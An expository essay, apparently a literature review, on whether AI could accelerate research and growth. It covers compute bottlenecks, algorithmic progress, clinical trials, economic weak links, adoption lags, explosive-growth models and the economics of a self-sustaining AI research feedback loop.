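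The data are too weak to settle the matter. Companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assume that it is always a third of the amount used for training, a ratio they take from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, a company can run the same number of large experiments every year, and Whitfill and Wu warn that their estimate for such experiments "could be badly wrong". Staff numbers include people who don't do research, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and salary websites.

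The estimate of strong substitution isn't secure either. It falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power differently, which puts it just below 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements. They consider the data behind the simpler price measure better, but add that if that measure were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result.

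Later work has not resolved the question. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on computing power as mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets aside the case in which experiments hold back progress and models only how AI thinking can replace human thinking.

If small experiments reliably predicted the results of large ones, a shortage of chips would matter much less. A researcher who can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size can do a thousand such experiments with the computing power of one large run. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed ability to predict this way doesn't alter σ, since companies already had it during the study period. To change σ, AI would have to be better than people at using small runs to predict large ones.

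### Improvements that appear only in large training runs

Some of the most valuable improvements in AI may be hard to recognise in small experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers took a small modern model, replaced its newer components one at a time with older ones, and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same performance.

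Most of the innovations Gundlach and colleagues tested made less than a twofold difference to efficiency. Together, the innovations made a small model 7.9 times as efficient as one built on the LSTM, the standard design for language models before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the innovations partly overlapped. Even after adding other studies' estimates for innovations they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small models.

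In experiments with models of different sizes, the newer Transformer design pulled further ahead of the LSTM as computing power increased. Extending this trend to the largest computing budgets of 2023 gave a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or nearly twelve doublings. More than ten of those doublings came from the move from the LSTM to the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The value of both changes depends on scale. With a tiny budget, the total gain might have been only twentyfold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring to hardware in ten years.

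Gundlach and colleagues argue that algorithmic progress might slow substantially if AI companies could no longer increase their computing power. Researchers could not benefit from designs that help only in larger training runs, and they might never identify them. A design might even perform worse than its rivals in a small test but better in a large one. Even a million AI researchers could therefore overlook a design as important as the Transformer if their stock of chips were fixed.

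The largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, so the figures for 2023 are a long extrapolation. They are sensitive to how quickly the LSTM improves with scale, and better tuning might have reduced the LSTM's disadvantage. The total is also smaller than the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5, and the study doesn't cover developments since 2023, including reasoning models.

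Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reading of the same history. Researchers may have looked for algorithms that suited large training runs because computing power was growing. If it stopped growing, they might turn to ideas that work on a fixed stock of chips, and the past would be a poor guide to how many they could find.

The results also make it harder to say how many times faster algorithms are improving than before. Gundlach and colleagues consider a company that keeps the same Transformer-based design and trains ever larger models. Its algorithms appear to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with the LSTM, but don't improve at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Part of a measured speed-up in algorithmic efficiency could therefore come from bigger training runs rather than more or better research.

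### Biology and the wait for patients

In biology, growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and human studies years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who worked in biology before moving to AI, describes these delays in detail but still expects a large speed-up. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, he guessed that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He imagines AI that does everything a biologist does, from analysing data to inventing new methods and directing experiments through robots or human assistants.

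Amodei's estimate rests on a small number of discoveries, mostly of tools for measuring or altering living things. By his count, biologists make about one a year, and together these discoveries account for more than half of the field's progress. He thinks AI could make them at least ten times as often, partly because the same few people tend to make several, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. He adds that many successful projects were small and unfashionable, and that most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

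He also argues that people could have made many of these discoveries earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took about 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. This example supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim that AI researchers could find new results in existing data. It is harder to say how typical the example is, because people remember the discoveries that could have been made from existing literature, but nobody can count the ideas that seemed just as promising and would have failed in the laboratory.

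Amodei doubts that biology could advance a hundred times as fast, making a century of progress in one year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and some experiments need several rounds that each take time. He is more open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, since many more projects could run side by side within the same waiting times. These are informed guesses, as he says himself, and his company sells AI.

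Clinical trials are the clearest case of a fixed wait. Amodei argues that they take so long largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit. Drugs that work very well get through trials faster, as the COVID-19 vaccines did. A standard statistical formula supports him on this point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% cut in bone fractures, a trial must continue until about 250 fractures have occurred. For a 70% cut, about 22 are enough. Amodei thinks medicine could still be transformed within a decade if each drug were delayed by about a year.

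Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, wrote *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* in 2026 in reply to a later interview in which Amodei again suggested one-year trials. She distinguishes a trial's chance of success from the time it takes. Only about a tenth of the drugs that enter trials succeed, so perfectly predicting which drugs would succeed could give patients up to ten times as many new drugs from the same number of trials. But each trial would still have to recruit patients and follow them.

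Trials of drugs for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, are slow and expensive even though researchers have an unusually reliable way to test treatments in rats. About 84% of osteoporosis drugs that reach the last stage of human trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. But according to Teslo, these trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion, because fractures are rare and unpredictable. Only two drugs for the disease remain in late-stage development.

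A long trial delays progress without necessarily limiting its rate. If ten times as many drugs enter four-year trials this year, patients see no benefit for four years, but after that new drugs can arrive ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly say that fixed delays could postpone a century of progress in a decade but would not prevent it. This reasoning applies best to drugs that researchers can develop independently of one another. If each new treatment builds on the results of the last trial, only two four-year rounds fit in a decade, however much thinking goes on between them. Ten osteoporosis trials at once would also need at least 100,000 volunteers.

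Better measurements could shorten the wait. A *surrogate endpoint* is an early measurement that predicts the outcome patients care about, as bone density predicts fractures. AI may help find such measures, but regulators must also accept them. Qualifying bone density for osteoporosis trials took twelve years, and Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and a slow approval process more than a lack of scientific knowledge. She also reports, based on informal interviews with people in the industry, that early-stage trials start about twice as fast in Australia as in the United States, because an Australian ethics committee can approve most of them without a separate review by the national regulator.

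Using AI to design better drugs will not bring about these reforms, and Teslo expects money to go to diseases where results appear quickly. This already seems to be happening. American regulators accept early measures in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but about half of those for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. By contrast, proving that a drug for ageing lengthens healthy life could mean following large numbers of people for decades.

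## How faster research reaches the economy and institutions

A drug that passes its trials still has to reach patients, and a better battery has to reach car factories and drivers. A large research speed-up can change people's lives only slightly if the parts of the economy that research doesn't improve hold back the rest, or if people take decades to put a new technology to use. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to the first problem. AI developers expect a large effect within decades or even years, while many economists expect the unimproved parts of the economy to limit overall growth.

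### Infinite software, 2% more output

Charles Jones, the economist behind the equation for new ideas, calls these unimproved parts *weak links*, after the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate.

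Suppose AI made all software infinitely good and free. Software accounts for about 2% of American output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate the gain using σ, the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how readily one kind of task can replace another across the whole economy. If tasks that make up a share s of current output become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, total output is multiplied by

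(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

With s at 2% and σ at 0.5, the exponent is 1 and output rises by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. The table applies the formula to larger shares and other values of σ.

| Share of output made infinitely productive | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.007 times | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
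| Half | 1.26 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The second row roughly represents AI that does all the work people now do at computers. Labour earns about two-thirds of American income, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of that share pays for mental work. At their preferred σ of 0.3, the economy would be only 19% larger even if AI did all of this mental work infinitely well.

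The condition that nothing else changes leaves the people who used to do this work idle. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there, the exponent would become 1/(1 − σ). The gain from infinite software would then be about 4% with σ at 0.5, and the gain from automating a third of the economy would be about 78% instead of 19% with σ at 0.3. A programmer can't become a nurse or an electrician overnight, so the gain would probably start near the lower figure and rise towards the higher one over the years.

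The history of computing gives some support to a low σ. In a talk in May 2026, Charles Jones showed that information technology has remained only a few per cent of American output since the 1980s, even though it became far cheaper and spread almost everywhere. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have shifted much more of their spending to it.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much past growth came from using machines for more tasks rather than improving them at tasks they already did. If American businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines improving as fast as they did. The estimate is rough, since it relies on ChatGPT's classification of which tasks machines performed in which years, and it falls to 57% if σ is 0.1. But it fits Benjamin Jones's result for laboratories,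 where the range of tasks AI could do mattered more than how well it did any of them.

In their simulations, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would be with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, or 13% in the version Charles Jones presented in May. In this case, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite incomes are impossible, so the model is of little use by then. The fast case also starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual American rate.

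Some critics think even the fast case is too slow. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen sooner than Jones does, and so predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. This prediction is consistent with the whole table above if the economy moves from the top row to the bottom one in fifteen years instead of fifty.

### Speeding up research or ordinary work

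Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI will add more to growth by doing ordinary jobs than by doing research. They question whether research is the right part of the economy to focus on.

Between 1988 and 2022, output per hour of American work grew by about 1.9% a year. About half of this came from workers having more equipment and buildings. Total factor productivity, the part that extra equipment and labour don't explain, grew by 0.8% a year. US government statisticians attribute 0.2 percentage points of that to research paid for by private firms, and other work suggests a similar amount for public research. Research therefore accounts for about 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or a fifth. Better management, practice and the spread of existing methods account for much of the rest.

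These figures give a rough idea of how a research speed-up would affect incomes. If research produced results twice as fast and nothing else changed, productivity would grow by about 2.3% a year instead of 1.9%. A tenfold speed-up would raise it to about 5.5%, far more than any rich country has sustained but well short of explosive growth. Erdil and Barnett accept that fully automating research would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they think automating everything else would add more. A 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, perhaps five times as much as a 1% increase in research does, and the United States spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

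Growth accounting of this kind probably understates research's contribution to growth, because firms buy new equipment partly to use new inventions. In the standard model of growth, each point of total factor productivity growth adds about 1.7 points (1 divided by 0.6) to growth in output per worker once investment has caught up. Research would then account for about 35% of the growth since 1988, and a tenfold speed-up in research would raise productivity growth to around 8% a year. Even if research causes all growth in total factor productivity, a possibility Erdil and Barnett consider, a 1% rise in research spending would raise output by only about 0.3%, half as much as a 1% rise in labour.

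Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will take over research before it takes over other work. An American occupational survey lists fourteen tasks for medical scientists, and they judge that only six, such as writing grant applications, need nothing beyond abstract reasoning. Four of the five most important tasks also involve other kinds of work, such as preparing tissue samples or handling toxic materials. An AI system that could do all of this could probably do most other jobs too. If they are right, waves of automation will reach ordinary jobs well before a burst of new technology arrives.

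A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, gives several reasons why AI research could be an exception. AI researchers are expensive, so replacing them saves money even while AI is costly to run, and few regulations require a human to do their work. Companies that build AI also know this job better than any other. The reply adds that mistakes matter less in research than in surgery, because a few excellent ideas can make up for many bad ones. These arguments look fairly strong for AI research, which people do almost entirely at computers, and much weaker for medicine or materials.

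Output, like total factor productivity, also misses much of the value of a life-saving drug. The managing editor of the journal that published Charles Jones's essay writes in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) that better health or cleaner energy might matter more to people than AI's effect on growth.

### When AI gets better only at improving AI

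AI research could speed up without making AI much better at ordinary jobs or other sciences, if it mainly improved the narrow abilities that help to develop AI. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms can raise both narrow ability and the broad ability that matters to the wider economy, but only narrow ability helps to find still better algorithms.

The effect of faster AI research on everyone else depends on how much each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises AI's broad ability (the elasticity), and on whether that amount changes as AI improves. Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 10% a year and each 1% gain raises broad ability by 0.5%, so broad ability rises by about 5% a year. If AI then speeds up its own improvement to 40% a year, but each 1% gain raises broad ability by only 0.1%, broad ability would rise by about 4% a year. That is slower than before, even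 though AI research has become four times as fast.

The elasticity might fall this way because data is scarce. An AI system can test a faster piece of code thousands of times an hour and learn from every result. It can't learn as quickly whether its advice to a company was good, since the company may not know for years. Such a split is plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems.

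Cunningham and colleagues think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely, in the near term, in narrow abilities than in broad ones. They admit that this division is too neat, since programming and mathematics have economic value of their own. A narrow acceleration might solve old mathematical problems and produce new materials through computational chemistry, but hardly change messier fields.

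### How long a new technology takes to spread

Even AI with broad abilities changes little until people use it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption will set the pace of AI's effects. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building useful products, and changing how organisations work, which is the slowest of the three. For example, factory owners gained little from electricity when they replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors are dangerous, as in medicine.

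Charles Jones gives similar examples. Electricity and computers each took about fifty years to change the economy, and self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after they completed a desert race held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Jobs have weak links too. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better than they could. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, partly because they do much besides reading scans.

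A simple calculation shows how much slow adoption can delay the effects of faster research. It assumes that use of each new technology grows at a steady rate from zero to universal over a fixed number of years, and that AI speeds up invention but not adoption. At the ordinary pace of research, a decade adds ten years' worth of technology to what people use, most of it invented before the decade began. The table shows how much the first decade of faster research would add.

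| Years a technology takes to spread | Years' worth of technology gained, research 2 times as fast | Research 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.5 | 77.5 |
| 15 | 13.3 | 40 |
| 30 | 11.7 | 25 |

If technologies take thirty years to spread, a century of invention in a decade would give people only 25 years' worth of technology within that decade, and the rest would arrive later. People would barely notice a doubling in the pace of invention.

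AI itself may spread much faster than electricity did, because it runs on computers and phones that people already own. In surveys reported by the Richmond Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, 55% of Americans said they used AI in August 2025, and 78% of businesses had adopted it in 2024, up from 55% a year earlier. AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet had at the same stage. But these surveys count anyone who uses AI at all, so someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month counts as much as an engineer who works with it all day.

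Firms have seen much less effect on their results. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), which Cunningham and colleagues summarise, Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. If by productivity they meant output per worker, this implies about 0.6% fewer workers. The expected productivity gain is less than half a percentage point a year, about as much per year as research of every kind has contributed since 1988.

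The survey is weak evidence of what recent AI could do, since most of the three years passed before companies had AI that could work unaided for hours. Executives may also miss gains that their employees keep to themselves, for example by finishing early. And firms' results leave out much of what ordinary users gain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up chatbots. The answers implied benefits substantially larger than chatbot companies' revenue.

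Economists' forecasts for the next decade also vary widely. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and got 0.7 points. The higher figure would nearly double the rate at which American total factor productivity has grown since 1988. That would be a significant change if it lasted, but far less than a tenfold increase.

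### The case for explosive growth

All these arguments for slow growth assume that people remain necessary for many tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu consider what happens if they don't, and conclude that growth above 30% a year is plausible. One of their arguments is that enough investment could build a stock of cheap AI workers large enough to bring such growth without new technology. Another includes research and relies on *increasing returns*, which means that doubling every input more than doubles output.

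In today's economy, investment can double the number of machines but not the number of people. Jones and Tonetti put capital's share of American business income at about 42%, so doubling the machines alone raises output by about a third. If AI and robots could replace workers, investment could double the workforce too, and output would roughly double. Some of the extra output would pay for research, which would raise output further, and each round of growth would come faster than the last.

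Erdil and Besiroglu derive a condition for this to happen. Let k be the elasticity of output with respect to everything that investment can add, including AI workers. With λ and β as in the equation for new ideas, growth keeps accelerating if

λ/β + k > 1

Bloom and colleagues' estimates put λ/β at about 0.32, so k must exceed 0.68 for the two to sum to more than 1. k is now about 0.42, which makes the sum 0.74. If σ were 1, AI would have to take over roughly half of labour's contribution to push k above 0.68. With weak links, half would not be enough, because the remaining human tasks would limit output more and more as everything else grew.

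Even with weak links, a short period of explosive growth is possible. In the first table, making 95% of the economy infinitely productive multiplies output by 3.6 when σ is 0.3. This adds 4.4% a year to growth if it happens over thirty years, or about 29% a year if it happens over five. In the five-year case, ordinary growth would bring the total above 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that a one-off gain can produce explosive growth for a while if automation happens quickly enough.

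MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that an industrial expansion could follow the intellectual one. Once machines can do physical work as well as mental work, factories can build robots, which build more factories, without waiting for the human workforce to grow. This is the most direct reply to the weak-link argument, because robots would take over the physical tasks that would otherwise limit growth. But it requires good, cheap robots as well as brilliant software, and ordinary factories would have to build the first generations of them. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, criticise forecasts that ignore the difference between AI, which can grow at the speed of computing, and physical capital and labour, which cannot.

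Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and find most of them unlikely to be decisive. Some are too vague. Land and energy, for example, must eventually limit growth, but nobody has shown that they would do so before output had grown tenfold. Regulation is a more serious obstacle, although using it to hold growth down would probably require lasting cooperation among governments that could each gain a lot by dropping out. Local opposition can also slow progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026.

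In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They also warned that growth models may fail in conditions so different from those in which economists have tested them. Explosive growth seems to depend more on whether AI and robots come to do nearly all kinds of work than on how fast research runs. A tenfold speed-up in research could make that happen much sooner, but until then it would probably raise growth by a few percentage points.

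Adoption that fast would also be hard on workers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the costs of adjusting to a technology rise with the speed of its adoption, as some economists think happened when Chinese imports displaced American manufacturing. Suppose 2.5% of the people in an occupation retire each year. If AI halved the number of workers needed over 27 years, employers could stop hiring and nobody would lose a job. If it did so in five years, only 12% of the workers would have retired, and another 38% would have to find other work.

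### Effects that need few users

The weak links that slow AI's benefits may speed up its harms. Charles Jones gives the example of someone using AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. An attacker can break a chain by damaging a single link, and doesn't have to wait for other firms to reorganise.

In the same model of the economy, losing most of a task lowers output far more than unlimited improvement in it raises output. With σ at 0.5, making a task with a 2% share of output infinitely productive raises total output by 2%. Cutting that task to a tenth of its normal level lowers total output by 15%, and cutting it to a hundredth lowers output by two-thirds. Software fits this pattern. An infinite supply of it would make nobody rich, but a country whose banks, hospitals and power stations lost nearly all of theirs would be in serious trouble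 within days. The loss would shrink as people restored old systems or found ways to manage without software, so these figures describe the first weeks better than a whole year.

Weapons also need only a few users to do harm. Jones imagines a virus more lethal than Ebola that causes no symptoms for three months, and notes that nuclear weapons are manageable partly because few people have them. Defenders can use the same AI to find and repair weaknesses, but a repair protects only the organisations that install it. Defence therefore depends more on wide adoption than attack does, and organisations slow to adopt AI may also be slow to protect themselves from it.

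A shift in power can also happen without wide adoption. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* concedes that automating ordinary jobs might add more to growth, but argues that automating research on AI, chips, cyberattack and military technology would add more to a country's power. Competing governments would then put that research first, even if their citizens gained more from cheaper services. Only one army and its suppliers would have to adopt the results, which is slow in peacetime but still much quicker than changing a whole economy.

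Cunningham and colleagues add that if AI progress accelerated, a company or state with a small lead in technical skill could gain a large lead in power. They also worry that rapid technological change might temporarily give political elites more power, which they could use to take control of institutions and keep it after the surge ended. All of this could happen without showing up in the growth figures.

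## Whether a speed-up in AI research would sustain itself

AI progress could keep accelerating through a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. But many technologies help to improve themselves without improving at an ever faster rate, as computers have in the decades that engineers have used them to design new ones. Without more people or chips, AI progress would keep accelerating only if the gains from the loop outweighed the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

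### A loop that slows and a loop that speeds up

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to halve the computing power the AI needs. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If doubling the number of researchers again takes six papers, the two of them need three months. If the next doubling takes eighteen papers, the four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, but only twice as many researchers are writing them.

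If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, two researchers write the next three papers in a month and a half, and four researchers write the following four and a half in just over a month. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so the number of researchers in the model becomes infinite eight months after it starts. Real progress would reach some limit before then, but it would keep speeding up until it got close to that limit.

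The tipping point between slowing down and speeding up is when the number of papers needed doubles. Forethought expresses this using the *returns to software research*, r, which is the number of times AI software doubles when the total research done on it doubles. "Software" means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training methods and data. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. In the example that slows down, r is about 0.6, and in the one that speeds up, it is about 1.7. In the equation for new ideas, r is λ divided by β.

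Because r describes how hard improvements are to find, researchers can estimate it from work that people have already done. The table combines estimates that Forethought takes from Epoch AI with a later estimate for language models, reported in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The last row gives the ratio for the American economy, based on Bloom and colleagues' estimates.

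| What improved | Doublings per doubling of research |
|---|---|
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Language models | 1.9 |
| Learning from less data by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning and scheduling | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| The whole economy | 0.3 |

Software has clearly been easier to keep improving than the economy as a whole, but it is less clear that r is above 1. Estimates for image recognition range from 0.8 to 2.4. These estimates measure research effort by the number of researchers, but researchers also had more computing power every year, so some of the progress attributed to them in the table may have come from the extra computing power.

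### Three elasticities whose product must exceed one

In the toy model, AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also applies while people still do most of it.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Further improvements are now harder to find, which lowers the growth rate of efficiency by β%. But better algorithms also raise AI's ability, say by c%. If each 1% of ability adds e% to research effort, effort rises by e × c%, which raises the growth rate by λ × e × c%. Growth speeds up if the gain is larger than the loss, or λ × e × c > β. Dividing by β gives the condition:

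(λ/β) × e × c > 1

The three factors are the returns to research, the response of research effort to AI's ability, and the response of ability to better algorithms. If λ and β are both 0.75, for example, the first factor is 1. A 1% improvement in algorithms then lowers the growth rate by 0.75%. If the more capable AI adds 1.2% to research effort, the extra effort raises the growth rate by 0.9%, so progress accelerates slightly. If it adds only 0.6%, the extra effort raises the growth rate by 0.45%, which is too little to offset the 0.75% drop.

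Even if AI does all the research, this condition fails if improvements become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. The condition can hold before AI does all the research, as long as each gain in ability adds enough research effort. It may hold only for a while.

### Does each new model raise research effort by 15%?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate two of the three factors and work out how large the third must be. They use earlier estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that AI companies' staff and chips also roughly triple. Because these growth rates are about equal, they put the returns to research at 1.

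Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines an AI model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. In Epoch AI's data, the score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, or about 4.5 points for each doubling of compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

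The remaining factor, the increase in research effort per ECI point, must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. An increase of that size compounds over 4.5 points to a doubling. So the loop sustains itself if doubling the efficiency of algorithms doubles research effort.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. The loop would sustain itself if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made the company's research 15% more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported working four times as fast with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56, where 1 is the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain over those 16 points.

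The 9% is probably too high as an average. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and research as a whole speeds up less than the people doing it. If research sped up 2.15 times, as Redwood Research guesses, the figure falls to about 5% a point and the loop's strength to about 0.3. The staff also reported their gain for Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the gain and the 16 points don't quite match.

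But the latest models may add more per point than the average. If the first eight points had raised research productivity by only 10%, the last eight would have had to multiply it by 3.6 to reach a fourfold gain. That is about 17% a point, slightly above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the response is rising, and conclude only that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet. Anthropic's employees later estimated their gain at 12 times, which would reach the threshold if it covered the same 16 points. However, newer models presumably score higher, which would spread the gain over more points, and METR found that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

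### How uncertain the threshold is

The 15% threshold is uncertain because it depends on growth rates that AI companies mostly don't publish. The table shows how the threshold changes with two of these rates.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Returns to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
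| 3-fold | 5-fold | 0.7 | 23% |

Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of tenfold growth in algorithmic efficiency, which covers all stages of training. With that figure, a gain of 9% a point would be enough for the speed-up to sustain itself. The third row is an illustration, but research effort may well have grown faster than threefold recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI that writes code had risen 100-fold in six months.

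The least certain factor is how much research effort rises with AI ability. Cunningham and colleagues say there is almost no evidence on this and suggest estimating it from a company's budget. Older research implies that one more ECI point has the same effect as running 15–30% more copies of an AI system. If companies spend their money efficiently, the gain in research effort per point is that percentage times the share of the research budget spent on running AI. For the gain to reach 15% per point, a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget this way. No company has published this share. It is probably still well below half, which would support the view that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, but it seems to be growing quickly.

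Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the loop is further from sustaining itself and would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to do so. That would put its present strength between 0.1 and 0.2. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, is also sceptical and expects friction to hold the loop back. Both wrote before METR's measurements at Anthropic came out in November 2026.

Forecasters have mostly considered a strong acceleration unlikely. In the survey that asked about a threefold acceleration of AI progress before 2029, the median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predictions, gave it 8%. But they answered in August 2025, before most of the gains that AI companies now report. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Even if one can, progress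 might not keep accelerating.

### Cheaper copies and abler ones

Combining all research effort into one number assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, rejects this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, so he separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

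In his model, research keeps accelerating on its own only if AI both gets cheaper to run and takes over new tasks fast enough. If AI gets cheaper but can't take over new tasks, a company may have millions of AI programmers waiting for a few people to choose the next experiment. If AI takes over every task but gets no cheaper to run, a fixed supply of chips can run only a fixed number of AI researchers, whose progress slows as ideas become harder to find.

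Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI model completes on half its attempts. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people still had to do half of all research, one doubling would reduce their share to 20% and the next to 8%. By this estimate, the returns for capability are 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. The estimate assumes that AI research resembles well-defined test tasks, so it is probably too optimistic about work such as choosing what to study.

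Efficiency is improving barely fast enough for the loop to sustain itself, which requires returns above 1. He estimates that the computing power needed for a given task falls about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of researchers grows about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07. If research effort tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, returns would be 0.84, and the loop would slow down.

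When Tadepalli varied all his inputs at random within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns that this is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The simulations are more useful for showing that the measurement of efficiency progress matters most. Both conditions held in 85% of the fifth of cases with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

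### How much progress would follow full automation?

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from the day an AI company automates all its research. They assume the company replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, and gets no more chips.

Thirty times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, would do 900 times as much thinking, but software would improve far less than 900 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden's simple model raises the 30-fold gain in speed to the power 0.5, which gives a factor of 5.5, because experiments still need computing power. The 30-fold gain in numbers gives a smaller factor, 2.8, because researchers also duplicate each other's work. Multiplying the two factors makes software progress about 15 times as fast. Surveys of AI researchers imply that it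 would be between 10 and 28 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden use a lower median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI will probably have found the easiest improvements already.

Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on r. Their estimate of r starts with Epoch AI's figure for image recognition and changes it five times.

| Adjustment | r after the adjustment |
|---|---|
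| Starting estimate, from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training also help | 4 |
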